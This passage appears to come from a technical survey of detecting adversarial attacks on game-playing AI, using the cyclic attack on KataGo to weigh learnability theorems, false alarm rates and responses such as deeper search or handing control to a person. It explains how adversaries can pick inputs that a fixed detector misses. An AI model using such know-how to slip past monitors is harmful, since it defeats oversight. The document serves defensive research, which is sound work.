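The test requires Q, which nobody has before the attack is known. A density score uses only P, which amounts to assuming that Q is the same everywhere. Suppose a new adversary avoids rings, and the four types occur in its games with frequencies 0.97, 0.02, 0.0095 and 0.0005. An alarm on every ring would then flag 3% of attacked positions and 10% of ordinary ones. The total variation distance is only 0.07, and the detector that reaches it flags positions without a ring, the opposite of the best detector for the cyclic attack. Richer features might better separate ordinary opponents from this adversary, but the designer would have to choose them without seeing the adversary's games.

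### Learning from familiar data alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when a learning algorithm can find a good detector from familiar data only. Their framework also covers sorting familiar inputs into classes, but the simplest case has one familiar class. For a detector *h*, the mixed risk is

R_α(*h*) = (1 − α) · R_in(*h*) + α · R_out(*h*)

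R_in is the share of familiar inputs that set off the alarm, R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that don't, and α is again the share of unfamiliar inputs.

The algorithm chooses from a fixed class of detectors, such as all those that a certain neural network can represent. Detection is learnable for a collection of pairs (P, Q) if some algorithm, given *n* independent samples from P, returns a detector *h*ₙ with

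average of R_α(*h*ₙ) − lowest R_α in the class ≤ ε(*n*)

for every pair in the collection and every α. The margin ε(*n*) must shrink to zero as *n* grows, and it must be the same for all pairs.

Fang and colleagues proved that learnability requires

lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out

for every pair and every α below 1. In other words, the class must allow false alarms and missed detections to be as low as possible at the same time.

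Overlap between the two distributions usually breaks this condition. A detector that never flags a position has R_in = 0 and one that flags every position has R_out = 0, so the right side of the equation is zero if the class contains both. But when some positions occur under both P and Q, every detector makes mistakes on them. In the ring example with α = 0.5, the lowest possible mixed risk is 0.20.

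More training data can't solve this problem. The best detector in the example never sounds the alarm when α is 0.1% and always sounds it when α is 90%. The ordinary games contain no information about α, so an algorithm that learns from them has to return the same detector in both cases.

Detection is therefore not learnable for the collection of all possible pairs, unless the class is too limited to offer a choice of alarm. Fang and colleagues proved a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on α. That result holds because different unfamiliar distributions can require opposite rankings, as with the cyclic adversary and the adversary that avoids rings.

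"Not learnable" means that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best detector in every case, but a particular detector may still work well against a particular adversary.

### Unfamiliar data without overlap

Detection can be unlearnable even if no input occurs under both distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that this can happen even when the class of detectors has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is enough to make ordinary classification learnable. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label as familiar or unfamiliar in every possible combination. Their result applies if, for every input, at least one detector in the class labels it unfamiliar, and if there is no limit to how many inputs the detectors can accept as familiar.

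Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the restriction on the class and calculated how large the error must be. They suppose that familiar data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, possibly with a tiny gap somewhere, and that all unfamiliar data may lie at one point inside that gap. A finite sample almost never reveals the gap. The risk weights missed detections by α and false alarms by 1 − α. If the learned detector accepts a typical unsampled point with probability *p*, missed detections contribute α*p* to the risk when the point is in the gap, and false alarms contribute (1 − α)(1 − *p*) when there is no gap. The larger of the two is smallest when *p* = 1 − α, where it equals α(1 − α). With α = 0.5, every algorithm therefore has an average risk of at least 0.25 in some case, however many samples it uses.

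KataGo's training data leave a similar ambiguity. If a legal position is missing from them, self-play might reach it in another million games, or might practically never reach it.

Several further assumptions make detection learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs.** Without overlap, a class that can represent every division of the inputs is sufficient.
- **Finitely many familiar distributions.** For each one, the class must contain a detector that is close to the best against all the possible unfamiliar distributions at once.
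- **Limited concentration.** The average of P and Q must have a density between 1/*b* and *b* on a space of finite size, and the class must have limited complexity and contain a perfect detector for each pair.
- **A minimum distance.** Every unfamiliar input must be more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones, and the space must be bounded.

Go technically satisfies the condition of finitely many inputs, because the board has about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. But Fang and colleagues also proved that AUROC is not learnable without overlap if the number of inputs is at least (28*d* + 14) · ln(14*d* + 7), where *d* is the VC dimension of the scores' pairwise comparisons of inputs. This result applies to any class of scores flexible enough to rank any single position as the most anomalous. For Go, *d* would have to be about 10¹⁶⁶ for the theorem not to apply, which is far larger than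 for any practical network.

The density assumption excludes the gap example. If *b* = 10 and the whole space has size 1, a region of size 0.001 can contain at most 2% of the unfamiliar data. An adversary that leads every game into a narrow set of positions would violate this limit.

### Uniform and non-uniform learning

Garov and Chaudhuri also relaxed the definition of learnability. Uniform learning requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that works for every pair of distributions. In non-uniform learning, the number of samples may depend on the pair, as long as the algorithm eventually stops with a good detector. In the table, "bounded" means that the familiar data lie within a known diameter.

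| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Non-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| Minimum distance | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| P or Q has a density that changes gradually at a known maximum rate | Possible | Possible if bounded |
| Familiar region is convex, in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
| Familiar region is convex and P has a density | Possible | Impossible, even if bounded |

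The "impossible" entries mean that no algorithm works for all pairs of distributions that satisfy the assumption. Relaxing the definition helps with unbounded data and with convex familiar regions where P has a density, but not when the only assumption is that the distributions don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri also disproved an earlier conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The counterexample is a class of VC dimension 1 for which detection isn't learnable, even though the class contains a perfect detector for each pair.

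Their detector for the minimum-distance case accepts any input within τ of a training sample and flags everything else. No unfamiliar input lies that close to a familiar one, so it flags every unfamiliar input. False alarms become rarer as the training samples fill the familiar region.

For *n* features and familiar data of diameter at most R, the proof divides the region into M cells, where M is less than (2√*n* · R/τ)^*n*. It shows that

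N = (M/ε) · ln(M/ε)

samples are enough for a false positive rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − ε. If R is ten times τ and ε is 1%, this gives:

| Features | Cells (M) | Sufficient samples (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 900,000 |
| 5 | 180 million | 420 billion |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ |

These are upper limits, and data concentrated in a small part of the space could require far fewer samples. If R is unknown, the algorithm first has to measure how widely the familiar data are spread. About 1,060 samples are enough to find, with 99.5% confidence, a ball that contains 99.5% of the data. But the number of additional samples needed depends on the size of that ball, so the total can't be known in advance.

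A minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar positions is hard to justify on a Go board. Changing one stone can turn a position that KataGo misjudges into one it judges correctly. If familiar and unfamiliar positions can also be one stone apart, τ must be less than one stone, and the detector accepts only exact copies of its training positions. Better features could put more distance between the two groups, but someone would have to show that they do so for attacks that are still unknown.

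### Detecting and correcting tampered inputs

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a method for detecting tampered inputs can be turned into a method for classifying them correctly, and vice versa, if computing time is unlimited.

Suppose a classifier with an alarm is right about an original input *x*. For every altered version within distance ε, it either gives the right answer or sounds the alarm. The following procedure then gives the right answer for any version altered by at most ε/2:

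1. Run the classifier on the altered input, and use its answer if there is no alarm.
2. If there is an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of the altered one until one doesn't set off the alarm, and use the answer for that input.

The search always succeeds, because *x* is within ε/2 and doesn't set off the alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, and within that distance the classifier can't give a wrong answer without setting off the alarm. Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 can detect changes of ε by sounding the alarm whenever an input within ε/2 gets a different answer.

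The search can require a great deal of computation. If an attacker changes the contents of points on a Go program's copy of the board, a detector that works against any two changes would let the program correct any single change by checking at most 722 nearby boards, because each of the 361 points has two other possible contents. A detector that works against 20 changes would let the program correct ten, but about 10²² boards differ from a given board at exactly ten points.

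However, the procedure needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust image classifiers more than a lack of computation, so even a slow procedure would be a breakthrough. This makes the theorem a useful check on published claims. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy under attacks for which the best classifier achieved 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

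The theorem does not cover the cyclic attack, which involves no tampering, but a simpler argument applies to alarms for wrong evaluations. With a half-point komi, Go has no draws, so if KataGo's evaluation favors the wrong player, the other player must be winning. Suppose the evaluation favors the wrong player in 100 of 10,000 positions, and an alarm catches 90 of these with 50 false alarms. Reversing the evaluation at every alarm would leave the 10 missed errors and add 50 new ones, for a total of 60 instead of 100. With 300 false alarms, this would leave 310 errors.

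If more than half of an alarm's warnings are correct, the alarm can be used to make a better evaluator without any search. Building such an alarm is therefore at least as hard as building an evaluator with the same improvement. An alarm can be easier to build only if the operator accepts that most of its warnings will be false.

### Limited computation

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, include the cost of computation. They proved that every classification task that is learnable within certain limits has at least one of the following:

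- an attack that makes every defender with a much smaller budget answer mostly wrongly, without the defender being able to tell the attack from natural inputs
- a defence that answers mostly correctly or detects the attack, against every attacker with a much smaller budget.

"Much smaller" means below roughly the square root of the larger budget. If training an agent takes 10²² operations, the square root is 10¹¹, which a modern graphics processor can perform in less than a second. The adversaries that beat the defended KataGo networks used between 5% and 26% of their victims' training computation, so neither guarantee applies to these adversaries.

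Gluch and colleagues constructed tasks with many valid answers in which a defender that does extra computation after receiving the input withstands attacks that defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. Choosing a Go move is also a task with many valid answers, and tree search is extra computation of this kind. But the constructed tasks are very different from Go, where KataGo still lost to most cyclic attacks when it used ten million visits per move.

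### Samples that depend on the agent

Most of these learning theorems assume independent samples from a fixed distribution P. Taking one position from each of KataGo's self-play games would remove the dependence within games, but P would still change during training, because it depends partly on the moves of a network that kept changing.

The total variation bound doesn't require independence. P and Q can be distributions over complete games, or over all moves up to a certain turn. For complete games, the bound puts a number on how closely a winning adversary can imitate an ordinary opponent:

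adversary's win rate ≤ ordinary opponent's win rate + TV(P, Q)

At a total variation distance of 0.05, for example, the adversary can win at most five percentage points more often.

In the original cyclic attack, a large difference between attacked and ordinary games probably appears well before the end. Wu estimates that vulnerable large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. If 90% of attacked games contained such a ring while the victim could still save it, the total variation distance at that stage would be at least 0.899. A good detector would then exist in principle, but its designer would have to know that rings matter.

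### An adversary that chooses last

The learnability definitions fix P and Q before the algorithm draws its samples, but a real adversary can choose Q after studying the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such an adversary can repeat a single input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. The total variation bound still holds for this Q, but the detector's true positive rate is zero.

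Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that worst-case results may be too pessimistic for ordinary benchmarks, because no opponent chooses the unfamiliar data. In Go, an opponent does choose the unfamiliar positions, but only from those it can reach by legal play against the particular agent it is attacking. It may be unable to produce the distributions that make detection impossible, so the impossibility theorems don't prove that a Go detector must fail.

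The minimum-distance detector catches every input more than τ from the familiar data, even if an adversary chooses the input after the detector is fixed. It isn't guaranteed to catch closer inputs, so an adversary would look for those.

Another solution is to choose the detector after the attack. Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues, trains a classifier on familiar data and then receives a batch of unlabelled test inputs. An adversary may have chosen these inputs with full knowledge of the classifier. Rejectron searches for other classifiers that agree with the original on the training data but disagree with it on many test inputs, and it gives no answer on the inputs where they disagree. If an adversary exploits the same mistake many times, the disagreement is easier to find.

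A Go server could apply the same idea to a batch of recent games. However, with *n* training inputs and *n* test inputs, the guaranteed error rate is about √(*d*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the VC dimension. If *d* were 10 million, an error rate of 1% would require about 100 billion training positions and as many test positions. The method also can't decide until the batch is complete, which is too late for the first attacked game.

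### Guarantees without identifying the attacker

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied a learner that handles inputs one at a time in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. Inputs are drawn independently from P, but an adversary can insert any number of its own. For each input, the learner either predicts a yes-or-no label or abstains, and then receives the true label. It is never told which inputs the adversary inserted. A wrong prediction on any input counts as an error, but an abstention counts only on inputs from P.

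Goel and colleagues describe a learner that doesn't need to detect single outliers, a task they call "nearly impossible". It keeps track of all the rules that fit the labels so far, predicts when a mistake would rule out a large share of them, and otherwise abstains. This limits the number of mistakes an adversary can cause.

The limit depends on whether the learner knows P. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner who knows P can limit its mistakes over T rounds to

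*d* · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

with an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs. For *d* = 10 and T = 10,000, this allows at most 320 mistakes. The guarantee holds even if the adversary adapts to the learner's earlier decisions.

Without knowledge of P, the errors grow much faster. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that wrong predictions and unnecessary abstentions together must grow at least in proportion to √T, even for some classes with *d* = 1. In their construction, the inputs arrive in about √T blocks, only one of which contains ordinary inputs, and the adversary makes the other blocks look just as likely to be the ordinary one. Blanchard and colleagues determined the best possible balance between mistakes and unnecessary abstentions against an adversary that fixes its inputs in advance. For any 0 ≤ *c* < 1, the learner can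 keep its mistakes proportional to T^*c* and its unnecessary abstentions proportional to *d* · T^(1 − *c*). They obtained similar limits, with larger factors, against adaptive adversaries for some classes.

These guarantees show that a learner can withstand an adaptive adversary without recognizing it, but a Go program in a match lacks the feedback they require. Nobody tells KataGo after each turn who is really winning, and its network doesn't learn between moves. An operator could treat each game as one round by checking a single position, such as the one at move 100, and having a stronger analyst label it afterwards. Even then, the theorem would limit only the total number of mistakes over many games, and a single mistake could lose a game.

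## What the agent does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a better result. The agent can respond by searching longer, consulting another evaluator or choosing a safer move. Its operator can let a person take over, or store the position for later training. A false alarm does far more harm with some of these responses than with others.

### Searching longer

A longer search helps if the game can still be saved and the extra visits expose the agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues tested this on ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits per move, had lost to an early version of the cyclic adversary. In each game, the team's expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more visits at that position and recorded its preferred move.

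| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move postpones the decision, typically with a threat that the opponent must answer. Over whole games, KataGo could win more often with more search because it forms fewer rings. The positions here were fixed, so this can't explain the improvement.

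Some of the mistakes were hard to correct even though the capture was close. In six other positions, only three moves separated the losing move from the capture. KataGo found a winning move in five of them with 500,000 visits, but the sixth took between 1 million and 2.5 million.

The final adversary, trained against victims using up to 131,072 visits, set traps that were much harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this adversary while using a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

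Time also limits this response. If ten million visits take more than an hour, 500,000 take more than three minutes and a billion take more than four days. Using 500,000 visits on each of 125 turns would add over six hours to a game, but using them only after an alarm, once or twice a game, would add a few minutes.

Search can also make a move worse when it relies on poor value estimates. The master's thesis *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations* (Rajamäe, 2026) used Stockfish to compare the moves of four AlphaZero-style chess agents with the moves their networks preferred before search. It measured uncertainty by how much the search's results varied below the chosen move. Mistakes were concentrated in the uncertain positions, so the measure worked as an alarm.

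Search reduced the average loss for all four agents in the less uncertain half of positions, but in the most uncertain 5%, each agent's median loss was higher with search. For the agent trained only by self-play, the median was 1.28 pawns with search and 1.04 without. The agents were weak, and their search included random noise that may have caused some of the errors. The thesis compares only search with no search, so it doesn't show that a longer search would be worse than a short one.

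### Whether the alarm comes in time

Wang and colleagues measured the distance from the decisive mistake to the capture in 25 of the adversary's wins at each search level. The average was 6.36 moves with less search (standard deviation 2.87) and 8.36 moves with ten million visits (standard deviation 2.69). If the true averages were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

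These counts include both players' moves, so the victim has only three or four turns between the mistake and the capture. KataGo's win estimate often collapses one move before the capture, so an alarm triggered by that collapse comes about five to seven moves late. No response can save the ring by then, although the operator can still store the position for training.

An alarm can also come too early for a single long search. If it sounds 20 moves before the last chance to save the ring, a search would have to look about 26 moves ahead to reach the capture, and it could correctly evaluate the position as still winning for KataGo. KataGo could then return to its normal search and make the fatal mistake ten turns later. It would have to search longer on every turn until the danger had passed, which at 500,000 visits would take more than half an hour for those ten turns.

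### Consulting a different evaluator

A different evaluator helps if it correctly judges positions that the agent misjudges and the agent can tell which judgment to trust. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues studied both conditions in chess in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They trained one network to play as a team of different players, with an extra input that selects the player. During training, most of the players earned a bonus for placing their pieces differently from the others.

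The team solved more difficult puzzles than AlphaZero, including some of the Penrose positions, which are notoriously hard for chess engines. Its best scores came from counting a puzzle as solved if any player found the solution. An agent can't use that rule in a game, where there is no known solution to check the players against. With a practical method of choosing between players, the team was 50 Elo stronger than AlphaZero, compared with 30 Elo for its best single player.

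In Go, averaging the evaluations could hide the warning. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning and a second program gives KataGo 20%, the average is about 60%, which still looks like a lead. Using the lower estimate would preserve the warning, but any weak evaluator could then cause unnecessary defensive moves.

Playing the position out would be a better way to settle the disagreement, with the second program attacking the ring and KataGo defending it. If the second program captures the ring, KataGo's estimate was probably wrong. But this test only works if the second program is able to carry out the capture, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings.

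### Choosing a safer move

A safer move helps if the agent can identify it without relying on the evaluation in doubt, and if the agent is far enough ahead to still win after playing it. Victims of the cyclic attack often have such a lead. In the game with the fatal move 189, Black could have saved the ring and still won by a huge margin.

There is some evidence that general caution helps. Partway through the cyclic adversary's training, its win rate against an early KataGo checkpoint began to fall. Wang and colleagues suspect that this checkpoint evaluated the positions no better than later checkpoints did, but played more defensive moves when it was far ahead.

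The researchers' rule against early passes is a precaution that always applies, so it needs no alarm. The adversary that relied on early passes lost all 1,000 games against KataGo with this rule. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly in ordinary play. KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits. But the rule protected KataGo only against an attack the researchers already knew about.

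*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general method for programs that have too little computing power to search deeply. The network has a policy head and a separate belief head, which is meant to estimate how reliable the network's judgement of the position is. When the belief head signals high risk, a gate suppresses moves that the policy head rates too confidently. To keep the belief head independent, training blocks the policy's error signal from changing it.

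Yaghoubi and colleagues report better play without search and 30% fewer blunders in the endgame, which they attribute to better judgement of when to pass. The evidence is thin because they give no table of win rates and no test against an adversary. Their published procedure trains the network to predict moves but includes no separate target for risk, so it is unclear why the belief head would learn to detect risk.

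The belief head also averages its features over the whole board before it estimates the risk, so it produces a single estimate for the position. That estimate can reduce confidence in the preferred move, but it doesn't identify a safer one. If the policy head gives the saving move a probability of 0.001, suppressing the preferred move would probably just promote another bad move.

### Handing over to a person

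A person can help if they understand the position better than the agent does and take over early enough. Human takeover suits the cyclic attack because people can often find the saving moves easily. KataGo is the stronger player in ordinary positions, so the person should return control once the ring of stones is safe.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives theoretical support for handing over. Its agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable. The result assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. Go violates this assumption if similarity is measured by how many stones differ, because a single stone can open or close a ring.

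Timing was the main problem in an experiment on CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When tested on levels with the coin in random places, it often ran past the coin. A second agent, trained on the new levels, acted as the expert.

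Asking for help improved the agent's results with every method of choosing when to ask. But alarms based on the agent's action probabilities went off mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better than these alarms, and about as well as an anomaly detector that used the network's internal features. Those features apparently didn't represent the coin at all, since in training the agent could succeed by always running right.

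Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand over in 19 environments, including video games and simulated robot tasks. The score for each step was

reward − α · (average reward per step)

where the second term applied only when the expert was in control, and α, between 0 and 1, set the price of help. No method was best in more than three environments, and random requests were again surprisingly strong. Alarms based on the agent's action probabilities clearly beat the anomaly detector in 10 of the 19. The experts were simulated and always charged the same price, whereas a person may be slow, tired or busy.

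Random requests work well when an error can be corrected over many turns. Suppose the victim could still save the ring on any of 40 turns, and a person checks each turn with a probability of 10%. The chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%. If the person checks only 1% of turns, the chance falls to 33%. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary turns therefore has to catch more than a third of such attacks to do better than random checks at the same rate.

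### Storing the position for training

Storing a position can help the agent in later games, though not in the current one, so it can be useful even after a late alarm. It helps if further play from the position reveals the correct result and the agent is likely to face similar positions again.

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (2025) uses uncertainty to decide where self-play should branch. It measures uncertainty with the label change rate, which is based on how often independent continuations from the same position give different results. If a player wins a fraction *p* of the continuations, two of them differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.50 when *p* is 50% and 0.02 when *p* is 99%. The method starts extra games from positions with a high rate, tries moves that the search ranked just below its first choice, and combines the results into a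 less noisy training label.

Ten variations per game gave the best balance. Sample efficiency improved by 58.5% on a 9×9 board early in training and by 47.3% on a 19×19 board late in training. According to the slides for *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, when search changed the network's preferred move, 79% of the new choices were among the network's top three alternatives. Those alternatives are therefore sensible places to branch, but the method would rarely branch from a ring that KataGo rates as 99% safe.

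Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, select positions by how wrong the agent turned out to be. They define the regret of a position at turn *t* as

regret(*t*) = average of (V(*i*) − *z*)² over all turns *i* from *t* to the end

V(*i*) is the search's value for the chosen move and *z* is the game's result. Suppose values run from −1 to 1, and the search gives a player who eventually loses a value of 0.98 for 60 turns and −0.98 for the last 40. The regret at the start of these 100 turns is about 2.35, out of a maximum of 4. Unlike the label change rate, regret is high for confident errors, but the agent can calculate it only after the game.

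An extra output of the network learns to rank positions by regret, and this ranking determines which positions are stored. Some training games then restart from the stored positions. Tsai and colleagues used this method to train an already strong 9×9 Go network for 40 more rounds. Its win rate against a KataGo network of the same depth rose from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary AlphaZero training reached 70.2%, and restarting from randomly chosen positions reached 69.2%.

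In a separate 9×9 run from scratch, the average regret of stored positions fell from 0.655 to 0.296. Learning probably explains only part of that fall. The method stores positions that had high regret in one game, so some would have lower regret in the next game even if the network stayed the same.

The 9×9 results also do not test the cyclic attack, because Wang and colleagues' adversary formed rings only on boards of at least 12×12. Self-play rarely produces the capture that would give a ring high regret, so the stored positions would have to come from games against an adversary. Retraining on those positions still might not stop a newly trained adversary.

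### How many alarms are false

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Tsai and colleagues note that a 19×19 game often exceeds 250 moves, or 125 decisions for each player. If the false positive rate is 1% per decision and false alarms are independent, the share of normal games with at least one is

1 − 0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 72%

Suppose one game in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. The share of alarmed games that are attacks is then

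(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.72) ≈ 0.13%

Before the alarm, the chance of an attack was 0.10%, so the alarm provides very little information.

The next table shows the effect of stricter thresholds. The shares of attacks caught are assumptions.

| False positives per decision | Attacks caught | Normal games with an alarm | Alarmed games that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 72% | 0.13% |
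| 0.1% | 80% | 12% | 0.68% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 1.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.001% | 40% | 0.12% | 24% |

The agent could also keep the looser threshold but wait for several alarms in the same game. Suppose the detector has a 20% chance of flagging each of the last 40 decisions the victim makes before losing the ring, and still flags 1% of normal decisions.

| Alarms required | Normal games that qualify | Attacks caught | Qualifying games that are attacks |
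|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | Over 99% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 92% | 9.6% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 71% | 71% |

Pooling works here because attacked games cause many alarms. If the detector flagged each of the 40 decisions with only 5.6% probability, requiring one alarm would still catch 90% of attacks, but requiring five would catch just 7%.

The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent. An unusual but harmless group can stay on the board for many turns and set off the alarm repeatedly. If false alarms always came in runs of five, with the same average number per game, about 22% of normal games would reach five alarms, compared with 0.87% if the alarms were independent.

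The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the agent responds to an alarm. Suppose a defensive move would rescue 80% of the attacked games. If only 0.13% of the games that trigger an alarm are attacks, the move is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of winning a normal game by less than about 0.1 percentage points. If 9.6% are attacks, the limit is about 8.5 points.

A Go server could therefore respond in stages. If it hosts 10,000 games a day, ten of them attacks, and alarms are independent as in the pooled example, searching longer after every alarm would affect about 7,200 games but add only a few minutes to each on average. Playing more cautiously after five alarms would affect about 87 normal games and nine attacked ones. Calling a person after seven would involve about three normal games and seven attacked ones. The main drawback is the delay. Seven alarms take an average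 of 35 of the victim's turns, so a faster attack would capture the ring before anyone was called.
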